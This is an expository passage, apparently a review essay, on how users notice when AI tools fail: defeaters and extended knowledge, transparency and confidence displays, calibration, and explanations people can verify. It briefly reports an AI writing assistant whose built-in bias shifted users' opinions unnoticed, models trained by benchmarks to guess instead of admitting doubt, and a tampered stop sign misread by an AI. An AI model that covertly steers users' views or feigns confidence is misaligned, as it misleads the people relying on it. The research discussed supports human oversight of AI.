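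The idea comes from a debate about what knowledge requires beyond being reliably right. Palermos's *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration* discusses an example from the philosopher John Greco, in which a careless student picks the correct method for a maths problem on a whim. The method is reliable, but she doesn't know the answer, because she could just as easily have picked a wrong method. If she had used the correct method habitually, she would have had a chance to learn when it works and when it doesn't.

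Few people could give reasons for trusting their eyes, so requiring reasons for trusting every method they use would be too demanding. Greco describes someone who plainly sees a cat asleep on the couch and believes it is there. When something that might be a mouse flashes across the floor, she waits for more evidence. She may have no opinions about her eyesight, but she treats the clear view and the glimpse differently, and Greco counts this as sensitivity to their reliability. Palermos builds a minimal standard on this idea. A person may trust a reliable process simply because she has no doubts about it, as long as it works closely enough with the rest of her thinking that she would notice if something went wrong. Duncan Pritchard and Palermos extend the idea from abilities inside the head to tools.

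Naeem and Hauser describe two routes to this state. On the reflective route, the user learns what makes the tool reliable and uses that knowledge to recognise failures. For example, Saira might be a computer engineer who can examine EarSpeak's code and training data and reads about its updates and quirks. On the non-reflective route, she starts without that understanding but uses the tool for a long time and for many purposes, and its results feed into everything else she believes and does. Eventually, a wrong result feels off to her, even if she can't explain why.

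The non-reflective route is usually slower, and the user has little protection until she reaches the end of it. Neural networks also partly block the reflective route, because even their developers may not know why the networks work or in what conditions they will fail. Naeem and Hauser accept that expert testimony or a track record can partly make up for this lack of knowledge.

### What gives a failure away

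A user notices a failure because she has a reason to doubt the result. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater. A rebutting defeater counts against the belief itself. Naeem and Hauser imagine a cardiologist who has used a surgical AI for many years. One day it suggests cutting an important vein, and she begins to believe she should. But she was trained to handle that vein with great care, and the conflict makes her suspect the AI.

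An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the source of a belief. When a calculator's display flickers, its owner has a reason to distrust the answer even if she doesn't know the right one. People who know little about a subject depend heavily on these defeaters.

They do have some rebutting defeaters. Another of Naeem and Hauser's characters, Faiza, asks a chatbot where deep-sea creatures get their energy. If it answers that they get it directly from the sun, she can reject the answer because she knows the deep sea is dark. If it answers that they eat certain rocks, which is also false, her rough knowledge won't help her spot the error.

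Most of Naeem and Hauser's advice to designers and policymakers is about giving users more defeaters. Experts should be the ones to use expert systems, because they have the most knowledge that could count against a wrong answer, and society should keep training them. Companies should disclose what they can, such as the algorithm, the training data and the trained model, so that specialists can study a system's weaknesses and explain them to everyone else. A tool could also show a confidence level for each result. When a tool fails, the failure should be obvious, so an EarSpeak that shuts down at the first sign of trouble may be better than one that keeps producing guesses.

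Conspicuous failure has a drawback, though. If EarSpeak shut down while Saira was crossing a road, she would have no description of the traffic. A clear warning followed by a cautious guess might serve her better there. In either case, the device has to detect that it is failing, which is often the hard part.

"Expert systems for experts" is sound advice for surgery, but it does little to help someone using a general chatbot, since nobody is an expert on everything it covers. The cardiologist is also a convenient example because cutting the wrong vein is an obvious mistake. Her knowledge would help her less if the AI recommended slightly too much of a drug whose proper dose varies between patients.

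Naeem and Hauser acknowledge that some errors are too subtle for anyone to detect while using a tool smoothly, and they recommend that users stay aware of a tool that is prone to enough of these errors. Wheeler recommends the same thing, so the two sides largely agree about these tools. But this awareness doesn't help much with subtle errors unless the user has some independent way to check for them.

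Naeem and Hauser discuss a case in which somebody alters a stop sign so slightly that people see nothing odd, but an AI mistakes it for a right-of-way sign. A user relying on the AI would have no reason to object, since either sign would be normal at a junction. Naeem and Hauser argue that a process can be reliable without being perfect, and that laws against tampering with signs keep such errors rare. They add that it isn't reasonable to expect individuals to detect every subtle way their tools could go wrong. That seems right about what a person can fairly be blamed for. But the error could still cause a collision, so some of the responsibility for subtle errors has to lie with the people who build the tool and look after the roads.

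### Whether noticing has to be conscious

Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, thinks it can be enough for a user to stop relying on a failing tool, even if she does not become aware that it is failing. He is arguing against a requirement he finds in Palermos, that the user must at times be able to become consciously aware that a process is unsafe.

He starts with a dilemma about Otto, who keeps his memories in a notebook. People seldom inspect their biological memory, so if Otto consciously checks how reliable his notebook is, it begins to look like external equipment. If he never checks it, philosophers who think knowledge requires some care from the knower will hesitate to say that the notebook gives him knowledge. It seems Otto can have an extended mind or extended knowledge, but not both.

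Clark answers that the brain can be careful without the person knowing. He relies on a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and weights each source of information by its estimated reliability. On a foggy day, for example, it gives less weight to vision.

He applies this to a character of Pritchard's called Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room to match it. Temp's beliefs are always true, but Pritchard denies that they are knowledge because their truth has nothing to do with Temp's own abilities. Clark gives the helper Wednesdays off and introduces a second character, Temp2, whose brain gradually associates signs of Wednesday, such as the date on her computer, with bad readings. On Wednesdays she looks at the thermometer but disregards it, without realising that she distrusts it. If the helper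 began taking Tuesdays off instead, her brain would slowly adjust.

This fits the non-reflective route well and suggests how months of use might produce a feeling that something is off. But Temp2 is imaginary, and her case relies on one of several theories of the brain. She can also learn that the Wednesday readings are unreliable only if something reveals their errors. Real users likewise can't learn from errors they never discover, and if the pattern of errors changes, they will go on trusting the wrong readings until their brains learn the new pattern.

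Clark may be right that knowledge doesn't require conscious monitoring, but responsibility probably requires some conscious scrutiny. Someone who ignores a faulty thermometer without realising she is doing so can't report the fault, warn the next person who reads it or explain what she did. Clark himself says that conscious scrutiny has great value, even if a tool can be part of the mind without it. When a calculator gives a number far from her rough estimate, a person who can reflect on her own methods can ask whether the device is faulty or she pressed the wrong key. Operators who have to answer for a result need to be able to ask such questions.

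### Failures without a warning sign

Failures in many ordinary tools are easy to recognise. A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong. Radiologists know that an MRI image will be poor if the patient doesn't hold their breath, so they pause the scan when they see the patient breathing. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that most AI systems lack such indicators. These systems do fail in patterns. They are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and some image recognition systems mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas. But a user usually can't tell whether the case in front of her is one of the unusual ones.

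Buijsman and colleagues point out that people use feelings of doubt, certainty and ease to guide their thinking. If a tool's wrong answers come as smoothly as its right ones, those feelings mislead its user, and she carries on as usual when she should stop and think. Without a signal that something is wrong, she could trust the tool too much or, if she decides to play safe, too little. This is a problem for Naeem and Hauser's reply to Wheeler, which depends on a tool's failures feeling different from its successes.

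Buijsman and colleagues therefore suggest building defeaters into the working arrangement around the AI. Software can already compare an input with the training data and warn the user when it is an outlier. This gives her a reason to doubt the source. Other additions can supply evidence for a different conclusion. (The paper uses "undermining" for the first kind of defeater and "undercutting" for the second, which is not how Naeem and Hauser use the words.)

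They illustrate the second kind with NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. It examines all the medication the patient has bought, which may include painkillers for a pet. The doctor could learn this from a program that picked out vets' prescriptions, or by listening to the patient. But doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and may lose their licence or face prosecution, so a doctor who noticed an error could still be afraid to act on it.

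Buijsman and colleagues expect built-in defeaters to help people decide when to rely on AI, but acknowledge that nobody has properly tested this. Outlier warnings also have a predictable gap, since an altered stop sign, or an ordinary-looking case that the network misreads, may not register as an outlier.

### How many errors slip through

How many of a tool's errors go unnoticed can depend heavily on the user's own knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool errs once in 100 uses, and that an expert and a novice each use it 10,000 times, so that each receives 100 wrong results. If the expert recognises 80% of them and the novice 20%, the expert misses 20 and the novice misses 80.

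Epistemic integration requires the user to notice when the tool has become less reliable, which is harder than spotting single errors. Over 500 uses, the novice can expect to spot one error, or two if the tool's error rate doubles. But she would spot two or more by chance about a quarter of the time even if the rate hadn't changed, so two errors are weak evidence that it has. The expert can expect to spot four errors, or eight if the rate doubles. She would spot eight or more by chance only about one time in 20, so eight errors are much stronger evidence. At ten uses a day, though, 500 uses take 50 days, so even the expert may rely on a deteriorating tool for weeks before she can tell.

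An added alarm might sound for 70% of wrong results and 5% of right ones. Over 10,000 uses with 100 wrong results, it would sound for 70 wrong results and 495 correct ones, so only about one alarm in eight would signal a real error. The table shows how many errors still go undetected, assuming that a user who follows up an alarm always finds the error if there is one.

| Errors that slip through, out of 100 | Expert | Novice |
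|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 20 | 80 |
| Alarm hits are unrelated to what the user would spot, and she follows up every alarm | 6 | 24 |
| The same alarm, but she follows up only half the time | 13 | 52 |
| Alarm sounds only for the 70 most obvious errors, and she follows up every alarm | 20 | 30 |

In the second row, the alarm helps the novice catch 56 extra errors and the expert 14. The novice hears about ten alarms for each extra error caught, while the expert hears about 40. The expert therefore has more reason to start ignoring the alarms, and the third row shows what happens when users do.

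The last row poses the most serious problem for the reply to Wheeler. If the alarm detects only the obvious errors that the expert would have spotted anyway, it doesn't help her, and the 20 subtle errors still go undetected. An alarm helps an expert most when it detects the kinds of error she misses.

The assumption about following up also favors the novice. An alarm gives her reason to distrust a result but doesn't supply the right one, so Faiza may be unable to settle the question about deep-sea creatures after a warning. She could discard every result that sets off the alarm, but she would lose 495 correct ones.

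Improving the tool gives the user even less reason to believe any particular alarm. If the tool errs only once in 1,000 uses, the same alarm sounds for seven real errors and about 500 correct results, so only about one alarm in 72 is real. The user is still better off because far fewer errors do harm, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall along with the error rate to keep her attention.

Another way to keep people alert is to plant problems for them to find. Clark mentions airport scanners that occasionally show a false image of a suspicious object, which keeps operators attentive and lets supervisors check that they are. A hospital or an accounting firm could plant errors in an AI's output for the same purpose, if it could reliably remove them before anyone acted on them.

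### When the tool changes what its user believes

The arithmetic depends on a person's knowledge staying the same while she uses the tool, but Buijsman and colleagues collect evidence that it may change. In an experiment that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that was biased towards yes or no. Those with the assistant were more likely to write posts that matched its bias, and to express matching opinions when the researchers asked them afterwards. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted that opinion.

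The 30% figure poses a problem for Naeem and Hauser's view. These participants already held an opinion that conflicted with the assistant's suggestions, which gave them the basis for a rebutting defeater, yet most still didn't notice. Some may also have moved towards the assistant's opinion, leaving them with less to object to next time. Saira will sooner or later walk into a table that EarSpeak has missed, but a person whose opinion has drifted may never encounter anything that reveals the change.

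Factual judgements can shift too. In 2023 Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute gave people a biased AI to help them classify medical images. Participants made more of the AI's kind of error than people working without it, and they continued to do so in a second round, after the researchers took the AI away. Those who trusted the AI more made more errors. The study included only one unaided round, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. Buijsman and colleagues suspect that such changes build up over repeated use, which is plausible but so far only a prediction.

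To protect people's values, they recommend positive friction, designers' term for small obstacles that interrupt a task and prompt the user to reflect. This is close to Wheeler's search for something between invisible and intrusive, and it also needs more testing. Friction might make a writer ask whether she agrees with a sentence, but if her opinion has already changed, she may sincerely say yes.

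A more robust approach is to have people make some judgements without the tool. Buijsman and colleagues describe a Swedish study of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and one AI system examined the scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient went on for further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers. Because the radiologist formed an opinion without seeing the AI's, comparing the two could also reveal mistakes by either. Such independent checks aren't possible when a person and a tool have to work on the same thing together, as programmers often do with AI. For that kind of work, Buijsman and colleagues suggest having people regularly do the task unaided.

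## Showing operators what a system is doing and how sure it is

Operators keep their own judgement in practice by occasionally working unaided, but for most of a shift they have to judge the system by what its screen shows. Engineers have tried three main ways to make the screen help them do this. It can show the rules that hold when the equipment is working properly, so that a fault appears as a broken rule. It can show what an automated agent intends to do, its reasons and the results it predicts. Or it can show how likely each output is to be right.

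### Displaying the rules that healthy equipment obeys

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) were mainly concerned with unforeseen events, which they considered the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. Control room designers commonly listed possible faults and worked out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one, but this method can't provide for a fault that is missing from the list.

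Their alternative starts from rules that hold as long as the system is working properly, which they call constraints. A water tank has a simple one:

change in volume per minute = inflow − outflow

If 10 litres a minute enter the tank and 8 leave it, it should gain 2 litres a minute. If it gains only 1, there is a leak or a faulty gauge. The operator can tell this even if no designer thought of a leak there, but only if she can see all three figures. Nobody can know in advance which of these rules will stop holding, so Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that a display has to show every rule that matters to the system's goals, along with the values it uses.

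Similarly, in a set of accounts, opening cash plus receipts minus payments should equal closing cash. Horizon showed postmasters that their figures didn't balance, but Fujitsu held the full record of what had gone into those figures.

To find the rules, a designer describes the system at several levels, which together form an "abstraction hierarchy". Vicente and Rasmussen give five levels for industrial processes. For a small plant that heats water, they might look like this:

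- functional purpose: supplying 8 litres a minute at 40°C
- abstract function: the balances of mass and energy
- generalised function: heating, storing and moving water
- physical function: the pumps, valves and heater, with their capacities and connections
- physical form: what the parts look like and where they are

An operator can move up the list to see why a part matters, or down it to see how the plant achieves a purpose. If the water comes out cold, she can look at the energy balance, see that too little heat is going in, and check the heater without inspecting everything else. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which repair technicians and nuclear plant operators narrowed down problems this way.

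They also wanted operators to see when a rule was broken instead of having to calculate it. In an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, people estimated size either by eye or by arithmetic. Arithmetic gave more exactly right answers, but some of the errors were extreme, which made the spread of answers over ten times as large. A designer can let operators judge the tank's balance by eye, for instance by joining the tops of the inflow and outflow bars with a line that slopes when the flows differ.

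Designers have since applied the method to many kinds of systems, according to a review by McIlroy and Stanton (2015). But Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that people may overlook or misread even a complete display. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1994), in *Ecological interface design and operator competencies*, examined the effects of long-term use. In 1998 they reported on people who had run a simulated plant for six months. An ecological display could give people a good understanding of the plant and improve their performance, but only if they actively thought about its feedback. Those who learned superficially could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly.

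The method also requires someone to know the rules that govern the system. Engineers can write down the energy balance of a boiler, but they have no equivalent for the inside of a neural network that reads X-rays.

### Displaying an agent's plans, reasons and predictions

A diagram of the equipment won't explain why a program chose one drone over another. For automated agents of this kind, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model in 2014. They drew on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around her, understands what it means for her goals, and predicts what will happen next. The model sets out three levels of information about the agent:

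- Level 1: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes
- Level 2: the reasons for that action, such as constraints, risks and trade-offs
- Level 3: the outcome it predicts, with the chance of success and the uncertainty

A navigation app that followed the model might recommend the ring road, mention roadworks in the centre, and predict arrival at 6.10, give or take ten minutes. Chen and colleagues didn't think operators always need all three levels. Someone in a hurry might manage with the proposed action and the predicted outcome. Bhaskara (2017) noted in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had tested this suggestion.

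*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that best supports the model. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with an agent that recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasons, and the fullest also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

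The table gives the acceptance and rejection rates that Bhaskara reports. The last column combines them according to how often Plan A was right.

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

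People with the basic display were right only slightly more often than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting Plan A every time. Adding reasons made people better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Adding the uncertainty made them much better at rejecting bad plans but hardly changed how often they accepted good ones. Response times and workload didn't increase.

But an agent that is wrong three times in eight is unusually bad. If Plan A had been right 95% of the time and people had kept accepting and rejecting plans at the rates in the bottom row, they would have made the right decision about 89% of the time, which is worse than accepting every plan. In practice they would probably have trusted such an agent more and checked it less, so we can learn little from the experiment about highly reliable systems.

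Later reviews are more mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers 17 experiments, about half of them military. Workload rose in only two. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, only some found an improvement. The benefits of transparency were most promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or could take over from it, and there was little sign of any benefit when people could only watch. Twelve of the experiments used participants who weren't experts in the task, typically students or local residents. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

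*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with much the same task, in which a program advised students on which of two unmanned vehicles to choose. When the display showed how the program had reached its advice, participants accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general. This is discouraging if such displays are meant to expose failures. The fullest display in Mercado's experiment may have done better because it gave people a specific unknown to think about, such as the fog, but this is only a guess because the tasks also differed in other ways.

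### Calibration and appropriate trust

An operator who sees a system's confidence also needs to know whether that confidence means anything. A system is calibrated if the confidence it states matches how often it is right. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*:

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

Suppose a system gives ten answers, five at 80% confidence and five at 60%. If four of the 80% answers and three of the 60% answers are right, the system is perfectly calibrated on these cases. If only three and two are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at both levels. Researchers often average such gaps into a single figure, the expected calibration error:

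ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share of answers that are right − stated confidence|

The sum runs over the levels of confidence, *n* is the number of answers at each level, and *N* is the total. Here the calibrated system scores 0 and the overconfident one 0.2. (Ten cases are far too few to judge a real system. One that is truly right 80% of the time will still get six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight.)

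Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. A system that reported 70% confidence in each of ten answers and got seven right would be perfectly calibrated, but its user couldn't tell from the scores which answers to check.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See applied similar ideas to people's trust in machines. They define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. People accept wrong outputs when they trust a system too much and reject right ones when they trust it too little. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. A driver whose trust has poor resolution will trust a mediocre navigation app almost as much as an excellent one. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function or occasion. The driver might trust the app's routes but not its arrival times, and trust both less on the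 day of a marathon.

Lee and See wanted designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. They recommended showing people a system's past performance, some of its intermediate results in simplified form, and the purpose and range of conditions it was designed for. By their standard, a higher trust rating isn't necessarily an improvement. In Mercado's experiment, people trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the basic one, although the agent was wrong equally often with both. They may have trusted it too little with the basic display or too much with the fullest one, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

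### Stating how likely an output is to be right

A confidence display uses a figure or label to show the operator how sure the system is of each output. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had an automated aid for dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who could see the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many said they rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

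Tatasciore and her co-authors then tested confidence labels on 131 students, who completed 200 missions each. In each mission, a student chose between two unmanned vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers taught them that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels exactly matched the program's accuracy. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly" confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat" confident ones.

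Even so, the labels had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. The students did pay attention to them, rejecting 74% of the wrong recommendations when the program was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted slightly fewer of the right recommendations at lower confidence, 87% compared with 91%. So the labels changed how suspicious the students were, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

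The students had little room to improve on the high-confidence missions. Their rates imply they chose correctly on about 88% of them, and they would have reached 90% by accepting every recommendation.

The same experiment compared a basic display with one that showed how the program had scored each vehicle. Among students who saw no confidence labels, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91% and sped up correct decisions by more than a second. They rejected wrong advice about as often with either display (72% and 73%), although the fuller one made the program's mistakes visible, for instance as a missing symbol for rain.

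At these rates, the students made the right decision about 82% of the time with the basic display and 86% or 87% of the time with the fuller one. They were right 84% of the time in practice missions without the program. The program saved them time, but with the basic display it doesn't seem to have improved their decisions.

How a system expresses its confidence may matter less than one would expect. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, with help from an aid that gave its confidence as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. None of these formats helped people use the aid better. Graded alarms have done better in other experiments. An alarm that distinguishes "potentially too high" from "too high" seems to help people judge when to respond.

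### How people read a language model's confidence

A chatbot usually expresses its confidence in words, and readers also infer it from the style of an answer. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less and answered correctly more often. An impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

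In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the probability that a model assigned internally to its answer with people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. The study's models are now several generations old, and newer ones may word their answers differently. But trusting longer explanations more is a habit of readers, so it may persist even with better models.

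Developers can also train or test models in ways that discourage them from expressing doubt. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the best policy. They propose stating a threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score:

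*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, and answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models to state a confidence with each answer. The models lose points equal to the squared difference between that confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. The method improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas rewarding only right answers made calibration worse.

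Better confidence estimates from a model don't guarantee better decisions by its users, since the students with perfectly calibrated labels gained nothing overall. With AI agents, it also matters whether an estimate covers one step or the whole job. If an agent completes 20 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 67%. A user who sees "98% confident" next to each step could easily be far too confident in the finished job.

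### Clutter, extra load and false reassurance

Adding information to an explanation can undo its benefit. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy and an agent sometimes recommended a change of route. When the agent's message gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When the message also gave the age of the report, this improvement disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail made the message more ambiguous, since participants had to decide how much to rely on a report from an hour ago.

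Where information appears may matter as much as how much is shown. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. In two of their experiments, the screens showed what the automation was doing next to the pump or valve concerned, along with more detailed displays and announcements. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that this reduced perceived workload and sped up responses when something went wrong. In another experiment, a single agent ran the plant's entire start-up, and separate displays reported its activities. Operators with those displays noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant less. Putting the information on separate displays may have caused this, but the automation was also doing much more of the work.

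*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that showing more of a program's reasoning helped people who were good at controlling their attention but not those who were less good at it. A display that works for a selected group of operators could therefore do little for the general public.

One possible remedy is to let operators decide how much they see. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this in 2025 with groups of 73 and 88 students, who could ask for the fuller display on any mission. They asked for it on only 39% and 43% of missions, and 21 people in the larger group never asked. The students wanted more detail on missions they found difficult. In the smaller group, raising the stakes with a cash bonus made no difference. Having the choice didn't improve accuracy, and in the smaller group it increased workload.

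A system can also give people the information without a recommendation, so that they have to make up their own minds. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation. But the extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

Neither remedy deals with displays that reassure people without helping them check. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants knew before each set of missions how reliable the program advising them was. Seeing more of its reasoning helped them reject wrong advice when they knew its reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. The researchers suspected that people didn't study the reasoning closely when they expected the program to be right.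 If so, a detailed display can make a system look well checked when nobody has checked it. Trust ratings and average accuracy can both rise while this happens, so a company testing a new display should include wrong outputs and count how many its operators reject.

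## Explanations and records that users can check

An explanation can persuade a user that an answer is right, or it can let her check whether it is. The two are easy to confuse because both leave her feeling better informed.

People have long given two similar kinds of account of themselves. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) traces one to ancient Athens, where elected officials needed a persuasive story because they had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. The other comes from estate management, where a steward kept financial accounts and didn't have to persuade the auditor, who compared them with clear standards.

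AI systems can produce explanations that persuade users as well as explanations that users can check. Suppose an office manager asks an AI system for the notice period in a 60-page lease, and it answers "six months". A paragraph about why landlords usually want six months' notice might convince her, but a reference to clause 14 lets her check the answer against the lease.

### When checking is worth the effort

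Looking things up takes time, so a sensible person won't check everything. Checking pays when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the check, *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* is the loss she avoids by catching it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system gets 2% of such questions wrong, a wrong answer would cost the firm £2,000, and the manager's time costs £30 an hour. Reading the whole lease would take her two hours (£60) and catch 90% of errors. That would save £36 on average (0.02 × 0.9 × £2,000), so it isn't worth the £60. Looking up clause 14 would take five minutes (£2.50) and catch, say, 60% of errors, because another clause may alter the notice period. That would save £24 on average, so it is worth doing.

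The reference to clause 14 helps by making the check quick. The paragraph about landlords can change her estimate of the chance of error, but not the actual chance or how long the check takes. If it convinces her that the system is wrong only 0.1% of the time, even the five-minute check seems to save just £1.20, so she skips it.

If the system's error rate really fell to 0.1%, she would be right to skip the check, unless checking also took less time. The rule leaves out the harm of wrongly rejecting a right answer, and it assumes that the person who spends time checking also bears the loss from an error. This isn't true of a doctor who checks a diagnostic program to protect a patient.

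### Explanations and overreliance

In early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI that explained its advice than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone had usually done even better. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that was right 87% of the time, so anything that made them agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

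Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In each task, about 100 people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Other groups of similar size also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

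On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% without an explanation and 88% with one. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's choice raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those errors themselves.

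Explanations written by an expert didn't significantly improve decisions either, but people liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw one version of these explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

To account for such results, two of the researchers on that study later argued that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer (Fok and Weld, 2023, *In Search of Verifiability*). Highlighting words in a review shows what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the whole review. If a film review praises the special effects at length and then calls the film terrible, highlighting the praise can make an incorrect positive rating look plausible. By contrast, a passage from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm lets the reader check an answer about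 his birthplace.

Fok and Weld compare explanations of the second kind to certificates in computer science. It can take an extremely long time to work out whether a large map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, but anyone can check a finished map border by border.

Verification also makes inaccurate systems useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, and classifies the other images herself, she is right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

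Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others they did not. In the remaining three they did, but perhaps not because of the explanations, since people who saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence had done so too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies when the results were already known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. Their thesis also implies that no explanation can help with some decisions, such as those that depend on whether a defendant will reoffend next year, which a judge can't verify today.

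In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people accept fewer wrong AI suggestions when explanations make the suggestions easier to check. In five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, that path ran through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

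In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no notable difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 it reduced overreliance, presumably because following a path is far less work than solving such a maze. When the researchers gave the same path as a list of lefts, rights, ups and downs, people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the rule predicts when there is more to lose.

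In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, though, and the researchers knew where to turn the path blue because they had programmed the errors. A real system that could detect its path going through a wall would look for another path. To get the same benefit outside the laboratory, users need a check that doesn't depend on the system that made the error.

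Averages over many experiments are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference. This isn't surprising if, as Fok and Weld believe, most explanations researchers have tested don't let people verify the AI's answer.

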